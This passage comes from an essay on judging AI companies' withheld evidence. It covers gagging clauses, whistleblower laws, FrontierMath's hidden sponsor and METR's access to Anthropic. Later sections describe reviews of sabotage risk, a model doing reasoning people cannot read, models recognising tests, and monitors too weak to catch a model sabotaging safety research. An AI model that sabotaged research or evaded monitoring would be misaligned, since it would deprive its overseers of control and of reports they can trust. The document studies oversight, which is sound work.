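These delays make a clean public record less reassuring. METR's spring review counted the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating research as evidence that the model couldn't do it. That was reasonable because many outsiders were using the model, and some of them would probably have noticed and reported it. The argument would be much weaker for a model that only the developer's own staff can use. If incidents take three months to emerge, a lack of reports during the summer is mostly evidence about the spring.

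### Which way the error runs

When academic scientists refuse to share data, others suspect that the finding is weaker than claimed. The Llama 4 ranking was weaker than claimed, and critics of Google's chip paper think its results were too. In the cases of Anthropic's report on its research speed and OpenAI's late disclosures, the withheld evidence instead suggested that the systems were more capable, or more prone to cause harm, than the public had been led to think.

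The direction depends on what the source wants its audience to believe. Academics nearly always gain from a bigger result. A company wants customers to think its models are powerful and regulators to think they are under control, and the same fact can affect both beliefs. Anthropic was preparing to go public in autumn 2026. Investors might have welcomed the news that AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress, while a legislator might have wanted to intervene.

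Invented numbers show how much this changes the inference. Suppose a reader thinks a system is equally likely to be weaker than its developer claims, as strong as claimed, or stronger. The reader then learns that the developer is withholding the evidence.

| What the source wants to avoid | How often it withholds if the system is weaker / as claimed / stronger | Reader's estimate after a refusal |
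|---|---|---|
| Looking weak | 80% / 40% / 40% | 50% / 25% / 25% |
| Looking dangerous | 40% / 40% / 80% | 25% / 25% / 50% |
| Both | 80% / 40% / 80% | 40% / 20% / 40% |

In the third row, the refusal doesn't raise or lower the estimate, but the chance that the claim is accurate falls from 33% to 20%. Many statements by AI companies probably belong in that row. For those statements, a refusal is a reason to be less sure of the claim, but not to assume that the truth lies on a particular side.

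Unreleased models are the clearest example of hidden capability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that seemed more powerful than the best it had released. On a test of diagnosing past problems from the company's own research, Model 2 solved 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for the released Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz. On a broader index of capabilities, it was only about a month of progress ahead. Anthropic chose to reveal these results, but an outsider who judged the company by its products would not have known about the stronger model.

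An outsider who saw only the public models would also have misjudged the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), notes that one sudden jump in otherwise steady progress could explain the results from the public models, but not once the unreleased models were included. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who publishes forecasts, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Cotra thinks that METR's findings, taken at face value, suggest that very powerful AI will arrive much sooner than most outside researchers had projected.

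Mowshowitz has little sympathy for the people who were surprised. Staff at the leading companies had been warning loudly that progress was speeding up, he argues, and outsiders should have guessed that the secret evidence showed the same. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down for this reason. With hindsight, Mowshowitz is right that people should have taken the warnings more seriously. But a warning that one's own product is becoming astonishingly powerful is also good advertising. Readers who couldn't see the evidence therefore had some reason to discount the warnings, which led them to underestimate the technology. Publishing more of the evidence would have made the sincere warnings easier to believe.

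Some uncertainty would remain even if companies published everything, because disclosure can't reveal a capability that the developer hasn't found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that the company's models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

METR saw private evidence twice and both times agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of catastrophic risk, so these cases do not show that companies' reassurances are usually false. METR disputed the quality of the argument in one case and a claim about a threshold in the other. On this evidence, a lay reader should be most careful when a company says that it is just below a line that would oblige it to act, because a small error or a favourable rounding can then change the answer.

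### The cases nobody sees

Half a dozen cases are too few to show how often withheld evidence contradicts a public claim, and these weren't selected at random. The chip dispute and the leaderboard study became known because critics suspected a problem and spent months investigating it. As with Surgisphere, cases that attract this much attention make withholding look worse than it usually is.

Cases that depend on a company's cooperation have the opposite bias. Anthropic let METR read its private material and did not veto the spring review, though it could have. Companies that expect an embarrassing verdict are less likely to invite an evaluator, and a vetoed review would not be on the list. Both METR reviews also concern the same company, which may be more careful than its competitors or just more willing to let outsiders examine its work.

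Voluntary disclosure is difficult to interpret for a similar reason. The August report moderately reassured Mowshowitz because Anthropic had admitted to so many mistakes it could have hidden, but only assuming it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't tell whether a company that publishes 19 incidents had 19 or 40. They could estimate the number better if they learned about some incidents independently, from victims or the owners of affected websites, and checked how many of them the company had already disclosed.

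## How should we treat people who are not allowed to say what they know?

People who have worked inside an AI company know some of what it withholds. But many have signed nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal specified information, and some have signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company. When asked about a danger, they may refuse to answer or say only that anyone who had seen the evidence would be worried too. Anderson's advice doesn't fit these people well, because it was about experts who could share their data and chose not to.

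### The signer and the company

An engineer bound by a nondisclosure agreement will usually keep quiet whether the evidence is alarming, reassuring or dull, so a reader can infer little from the silence about what the evidence shows or whether the engineer is honest. But the reader still lacks the evidence, and sympathy for the engineer doesn't make up for that.

The company's position is different because it wrote the contract and can waive it. If it would lose little by releasing the engineer and still won't, the reader should interpret the company's refusal like any other, by asking what it would lose and why it refused.

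Someone under an ordinary nondisclosure agreement can't reveal a test result but can still call the company reckless. Someone under a non-disparagement agreement can praise the company but not criticise it, even over facts everybody knows. Readers then get a biased sample of opinions, and the praise in it is weaker evidence than it seems.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies often pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests" once the employee has earned it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was using vested equity to keep former employees quiet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Piper had seen an exit agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

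Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) reviews the documents that Piper published. OpenAI gave people seven days to sign, although their original contracts had allowed 60, and discouraged one of them from consulting a lawyer. When employees objected to the threat to cancel their equity, the company threatened to exclude them from its organised share sales instead. Without access to those sales, a former employee could own millions of dollars of stock and be unable to sell any of it.

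Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that he and other executives had signed documents containing such terms. He may have signed without reading every clause, but the report makes his denial harder to accept on his word alone.

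On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most of the people who had signed it. It kept the clause where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Mowshowitz suspected that this exception applied to some senior people, who tend to know the most. He also doubted that the message was legally binding, and noted that it didn't mention access to share sales.

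The arrangement had stayed secret because, as far as anyone knows, everybody signed until Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth, though he kept it after the reversal.

### What a secret clause does to everyone's silence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a company's 100 former employees have serious concerns about safety, and that half of those 20 would speak publicly if they were free to. If no contract stops them, ten speak and 90 stay silent, including ten who have concerns. A former employee's silence then lowers the chance that they are worried from 20% to 11%. If all 100 have signed a clause that forbids them to speak, all of them stay silent and the chance stays at 20%. Readers who don't know about the clause will still put it at 11%, because they will mistake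 silence required by the contract for a sign of contentment.

Suppose readers then find out that half of the 100 signed, but not which half. Of the 95 who are now silent, 15 have concerns, so readers should put the chance that any one of them has concerns at 16%. That estimate is too low for the people who signed and too high for those who didn't. A company with few critics therefore has its own reason to avoid secret clauses, since rumours of one make even voluntary silence look suspicious.

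The problem is worse when a former employee takes a public role, such as judging the safety of AI models for a government. If that person makes a bland remark about their old employer, the public will take it for an independent judgement. The person may be sincere, but nobody can check, and the clause that restricts what they can say also forbids them to disclose that it exists. Declarations of interest should therefore cover promises of silence as well as shares. Someone who can't truthfully make such a declaration shouldn't take the role.

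Readers of Mowshowitz's post discussed a partial remedy called a "canary", a dated statement that the writer has signed no agreement whose existence they can't mention. The writer takes it down if they ever sign one. Internet companies use canaries to hint at secret government orders. One reader's version disclosed a nondisclosure agreement he had signed to have lunch at DeepMind's London office. The scheme works only if canaries are common and kept up to date, because otherwise a missing one usually means the person never wrote one. Mowshowitz suggests the simpler rule that a nondisclosure agreement should not cover its own existence.

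### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously. The letter argues that staff are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

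The letter asked companies to:

1. stop banning criticism about risks, and stop using equity to punish it;
2. set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. let staff voice such concerns openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

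The last request is the most contentious, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. William Saunders, one of the signers, tries to narrow the dispute in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. Fear of competition justifies restricting only trade secrets, but a typical agreement covers both.

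Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the newspaper article that accompanied the letter. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signers' agreements may explain why they said so little, but people with only a vague unease could give the same explanation. The signers' request for a way to show their evidence to independent experts counts slightly in their favour, since someone with no evidence would gain little from it.

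### A benchmark with an undisclosed sponsor

Contracts can silence organisations as well as individuals. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. It kept almost all the problems unpublished so that developers couldn't train models on them. Leading models solved fewer than 2%. In December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, that had solved just over 25%. Epoch AI acknowledged only then that OpenAI had supported the test. Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch AI apologised the next month, after one of its contractors complained online.

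Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50, still unfinished, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI had needed permission from OpenAI to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

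More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark, and many didn't know who was paying for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, they had signed nondisclosure agreements themselves, but only to keep the problems secret. Most reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. If they had known about the funding, some might have declined to help a developer measure and improve its models.

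Epoch AI at first blamed its contract with OpenAI for the late disclosure, but conceded in a fuller statement that the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. So the contract explained why Epoch AI didn't name OpenAI publicly, but not why it didn't tell many mathematicians that an AI company was involved. Epoch AI had also chosen to accept those terms, and one of its leaders said it should have negotiated harder.

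OpenAI had tested its own model on problems it already had the answers to. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, but outsiders had no way to check this. The economist Paul Romer thought even the 50 reserved problems were a sham, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3.

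That prediction was at least partly wrong. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested OpenAI's released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the released model for speed. The test therefore shows that customers didn't get a model that matched the December score, but not that the score was false. To Epoch AI's credit, it published a result that must have been unwelcome to its sponsor.

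Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI paid for the test and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI alone owns a newer set of unsolved problems. Anyone can buy the programs that check the answers, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that OpenAI was the only buyer when the set launched in July 2026. But disclosing funding doesn't make a test accurate. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update to address errors in 42% of the original problems. Those errors may have distorted the scores more than the sponsorship did.

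### "If you had seen what I have seen, you would agree"

Some insiders ask readers to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence. Anderson would call an expert who did this by choice arrogant. When a contract forces the speaker to withhold the evidence, readers can still treat the statement as testimony and consider how often people in that position are right.

The speaker needs to have had access to the evidence. Outsiders can often confirm this from a job title, a published paper or the company's own statements. A job title can mislead, though, because large companies limit which employees know which secrets. Someone who worked on a chatbot's voice may know no more than a journalist about its tests for biological weapons risks.

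A statement also deserves more weight if the speaker stands to lose something by making it. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI. In April 2025 he and eleven other former employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about what he knew of the exit agreements. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a large part of Markov's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. But he had also gone to work for Anthropic, a direct competitor, which weakens the case for giving his statement extra weight. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* reports that the judge refused the brief partly because it contained factual assertions that didn't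 help with the legal questions before her.

Praise can be weak evidence for the same financial reasons. Fortune (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher named Ho who was starting his own company while a "huge proportion" of his net worth remained in OpenAI equity that he couldn't sell. A person in that position has a reason to be polite about OpenAI even if nobody threatens him.

Agreement among insiders adds evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose a reader thinks a hidden danger has a 25% chance of being real, and an insider is three times as likely to call it serious if it is real as if it isn't. One warning raises the estimate to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 75%. If both insiders are repeating the same internal memo, the estimate should stay at 50%.

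Ideally, the speaker commits to a claim that outsiders can later check. In 2026, staff at the leading companies warned that AI was speeding up their research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic later supported them. "You will see models do this within a year" is a more useful warning than "I can't tell you, but be afraid", and it needn't reveal any secret.

Even a sincere, well-placed insider belongs to an unusual group. People who think AI is overhyped seldom apply to build it, and those who think it is too dangerous often leave. Those who remain tend to find the technology powerful and their employer tolerable, and they talk mostly to each other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who spent two years at OpenAI, found the people he met there smart and serious about making AI go well, but he admits in *Openness on OpenAI* that he dealt mostly with the ones who cared about safety.

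Selection also affects who speaks. If each of a company's 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of becoming alarmed when nothing is wrong, about ten will be alarmed even then. A reporter looking for a worried insider will therefore find one whether or not the danger is real. If a real danger would alarm 10% of staff, the share of worried employees would be strong evidence of whether the danger is real, but contracts keep outsiders from learning that share.

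### Iraq's weapons

Governments have also asked people to trust secret evidence. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He presented some intercepts and satellite photographs, but listeners had to trust him about most of the sources. The United States invaded Iraq the next month, and teams that later searched the country found no stockpiles.

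Powell did have access, and several countries' intelligence agencies appeared to agree, but they were partly repeating the same source. The claim about mobile laboratories for germ weapons depended largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had talked to German intelligence and later admitted lying. In October 2002 the CIA had also published a summary of its assessment that left out many of the doubts and dissents in the classified version. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, but it found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgements, and most of the analysts apparently believed what they wrote.

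UN inspectors could also have tested the claim. They had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles at the suspected sites they visited before the invasion cut their work short. A lay reader couldn't have known in February 2003 that Curveball was lying, but could have noticed that the people asking for trust did not want to wait for the inspectors to finish.

Secret evidence can be sound. In early 2022 many people who remembered Iraq dismissed American warnings that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Those warnings correctly predicted a specific event within weeks.

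### What whistleblower laws protect

Insiders who can't speak publicly may still be able to report what they know to an official. California's SB 53, which also requires developers to publish their safety plans, has protected some AI employees since January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that companies may not make or enforce a contract that stops those employees from reporting catastrophic risks. The EU has extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

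| | California, SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Mainly staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, and failures to deal with substantial and specific dangers |
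| Whom they can tell | State attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or investigators in the company | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | The company, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

California's law covers more than illegal conduct, which answers one of the main complaints in the 2024 letter. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response. But amendments to the bill removed contractors from the protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the protections apply only to people employed under Californian law. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the law for excluding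 risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

Under California's SB 53, an employee who goes to the authorities needs "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger exists. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* reports that Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the former OpenAI employees, would prefer the easier test of good faith. The law applies that test only to the anonymous internal channel. The difference matters to someone who has seen one alarming result but not the tests that might explain it. The danger must also be large enough to count as catastrophic under the law, and few employees can estimate that. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think the protections are inadequate as written but argue that California could make them work by interpreting them generously.

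European law protects more kinds of people and overrides contracts that would stop them from reporting. It also protects people who go to the press in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of the law, so an employee who discovers a new danger that no rule covers may be unprotected. The American bill would cover such dangers and make agreements that waive its protections unenforceable.

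Lay readers benefit from these laws only indirectly, because most reports go to officials who may have to keep them confidential. None of the three laws would clearly have protected someone at Epoch AI who revealed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, since a hidden sponsor is neither a catastrophe nor obviously illegal. SB 53 now lets a safety researcher in California report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general whatever her contract says, but it doesn't stop her employer from forbidding her to tell a newspaper that the company's leaders are careless.

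## Can access for selected outsiders replace publication?

Contracts keep most insiders from describing a company's secret evidence. Some AI companies now show that evidence to a few outside evaluators, after agreeing with them on what the evaluators may publish. How much this helps a lay reader depends on what the evaluators can examine and how much the company controls who is chosen and what they write.

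### What each kind of access can test

Most outside testers send a model questions and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that this isn't enough for a serious audit. A tester can prove that a model will do something dangerous by getting it to do so once, but proving that it can't is much harder, because the next question might succeed. Commercial models also refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have complied.

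A developer can solve the second problem by giving testers a version without safeguards. Testers who can work with the weights can also retrain the model briefly to see whether that brings out a hidden ability, and calculate which inputs are likely to defeat its safeguards instead of guessing. They can study its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer, for signs that it recognises a test. But the weights don't show how the company trained the model or what its staff do with it. To learn that, outsiders need documents, data and interviews.

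| What outsiders get | Example of a claim they can test | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public model | The product refuses to help with a cyberattack | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Queries with safeguards removed | The model isn't able to plan a cyberattack | Whether retraining would bring out the ability |
| Activations or weights | The model still lacks the ability after retraining | How the company built the model and uses it |
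| Documents, data and staff | AI hasn't doubled the pace of the company's research | Whether the company left something out |

Companies worry that outsiders with deep access will leak secrets. Casper, Ezell and colleagues replied that a company can let auditors run their own analyses on the weights without handing over a copy, through a controlled connection or on its premises. Financial auditors already see confidential records under strict legal duties.

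An evaluator may have deep access of one kind but none of another. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with considerable technical expertise, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly check whether the final safeguard configuration worked. Even if the institute understood the model well, the public had only OpenAI's word that the released product was safe.

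Agents add another difficulty because they combine a model with software that helps it carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, pointed out that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator who tests the model alone may therefore underestimate the agent. Solaiman also said that repeating a test may require the model's weights, so others may be unable to check even a published test.

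### Who decides who gets in

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give selected researchers free queries. The programmes help academics who couldn't otherwise afford large experiments, but they mostly provide the shallowest kind of access, and the companies choose who receives it.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) made a different proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies' terms of service often forbid things safety researchers have to do, such as trying to make a model break its rules, and researchers who do them anyway may lose their accounts or be sued. The paper asks companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies, so that companies couldn't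 favour friendly researchers.

A safe harbour lets many more people use the access they already have, but it gives nobody new information. It is therefore useful for checking claims about public products but not about unreleased models.

European law goes further for social media. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers who study risks to society can apply to a national regulator for data held by a very large online platform or search engine. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. That December the European Commission fined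 X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public.

Under this system, the platform can't choose its examiners or veto what they publish. But the law covers what happens on platforms and search engines, so it wouldn't give anyone the right to read an AI developer's research records. Outsiders have mostly depended on invitations to see those records.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

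METR received the most revealing invitation so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work and held about 15 interviews. They also studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, which it did mostly to analyse the data.

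METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous.

The part of the argument that outsiders can follow uses an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of method, and other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. To explain the gap, it suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that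 Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

METR also had to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for the training run to finish.

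Anthropic offered more than METR had expected, including forecasts for a future model, but it could turn down individual requests. METR never used the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to, so it relied on Anthropic's records for how good they were, although this was probably the easiest part to test directly. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on that question, so the decision doesn't show that the answer was embarrassing. But a company can easily make promises about this division that outsiders would struggle to verify, and the public still doesn't know what the division is.

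### What METR could say about the redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the material it couldn't describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts and possible research bottlenecks. METR added that every redaction important to its conclusions was either listed in the table or described in the text. Some of these descriptions are vague because clear ones would have revealed the redacted material.

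A reader can therefore tell roughly which parts of the argument can be checked. The rise in test scores is public, along with its uncertainties, but the judgement that nothing is about to stop the acceleration depends much more on METR's word. Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a hint that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but nobody outside can confirm it, and secret evidence tends to seem stronger than it is because critics can't challenge it.

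The same table for some of METR's earlier work would have been much less alarming. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, its researcher Sato said the public report left out details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of these omissions affected the conclusions. Readers who know only that a report contains redactions can't tell these two cases apart, so an evaluator's right to describe its redactions is almost as important as the right to publish.

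Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions for much the same reasons the company later gave the House of Commons committee. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, an evaluator can also publish its own opinion on whether a redaction was justified. This would help lay readers a great deal, because the evaluator is the only outsider who can compare the company's reason with the redacted material.

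### How the terms have changed

In 2025, METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and made staff available for interviews. METR agreed with Anthropic's view of the risk but had reservations about its argument. It also warned that its methods at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

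The next review, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again saw the unredacted version, judged that the report mostly represented the evidence clearly, and summarised for readers what the public version left out. In its spring review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, however, METR did not assess whether the company had been right to leave evidence out. Anthropic had summarised its internal tests and survey instead of publishing them with parts blacked out, so METR had no specific redactions to comment on. A review that covers only redactions can therefore miss most of what a company withholds.

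In October METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report, on the danger of misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed no conclusions.

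*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), summarises METR's critical review. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It doubted that the company's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. The private version contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring systems had responded. After reading them, METR thought that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier than the public version suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

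This is the best argument for giving outsiders access. A lay reader comparing the two documents' conclusions would have seen only agreement that the risk was low. But the reason it was low matters, because a company protected by its models' limitations will lose that protection as the models improve, whereas good safeguards might keep working.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. As embedded evaluators, they work inside the company and see how it trains and monitors its models. Anthropic also sorted its arrangements with evaluators into three tiers. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

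| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | Whatever Anthropic provides for a narrow question | Must approve publication |
| Anthropic, second tier | Broader | No veto, but can require redactions in agreed categories |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR's six staff) | Similar to an employee's | Same as the second tier |
| METR's acceleration assessment | Internal data and interviews, with some requests open to refusal | Could redact any non-public information |
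| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | No veto, but can redact confidential information and request delays |

Replacing the veto with limited redactions is an improvement. A company with a veto can block a damaging review, and an evaluator who knows this may soften its criticism in advance. But Anthropic still decides whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories, and OpenAI's power to redact "confidential information" could cover a great deal, depending on who defines the term. A requested delay may be harmless for a report on general safety practices but serious for a warning about a model that is about to launch.

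### Anthropic's case for a few trusted readers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company should answer to the public for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant evidence, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and to publish reasoned conclusions with as much evidence as they can.

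This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Publication would give the details to everyone, including competitors and attackers, while an evaluator under contract can use them without passing them on.

The risk of a leak is real. METR (2026) reported in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator with access to several leading companies would be an especially attractive target.

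Anthropic doesn't automatically show the six METR employees the architecture of its models, because it considers architecture a high risk if it leaks and usually of little relevance to safety. The six are also walled off from the rest of METR and can't see customer data or material covered by legal privilege. But a design that let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read would be highly relevant to safety. Anthropic says it can approve exceptions, but METR has to know enough to ask for one.

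Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom supervisors place inside large banks. But bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and their agencies can order a bank to change its conduct. Their detailed findings usually stay confidential. METR can publish its findings but can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it depends on readers, customers and governments to act on them. Redactions therefore weaken METR more than they would weaken a bank examiner.

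### Cotra's case for evidence transparency

Ajeya Cotra, giving her own views and not METR's, thinks evaluators should publish much more than a verdict. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) defines evidence transparency as sharing as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind an assessment. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

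Cotra thinks outsiders should spend less effort verifying companies' claims about whether an AI system might escape human control, and more on producing new evidence, as scientists do. She argues that auditors can verify a company's accounts because there are agreed rules for what the numbers mean, but no such rules exist for measuring this risk. Companies' claims about it are also, in her view, too vague for anyone to clearly confirm or refute. She sees three benefits in publishing this new evidence.

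1. Companies would learn from each other. Laws and rivalry make it hard for competitors to exchange details privately, so their researchers rely on one another's public reports. Those seldom contain enough detail to copy a safety method and find out whether it works elsewhere.
2. Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less than company staff from moving quickly, so they would probably accept less risk in exchange for speed.
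3. Other experts could evaluate the evaluators. An assessor who publishes only a conclusion may be careless or too friendly without anyone noticing. If evaluators had to explain their evidence and methods, companies would find it harder to get away with hiring lenient ones.

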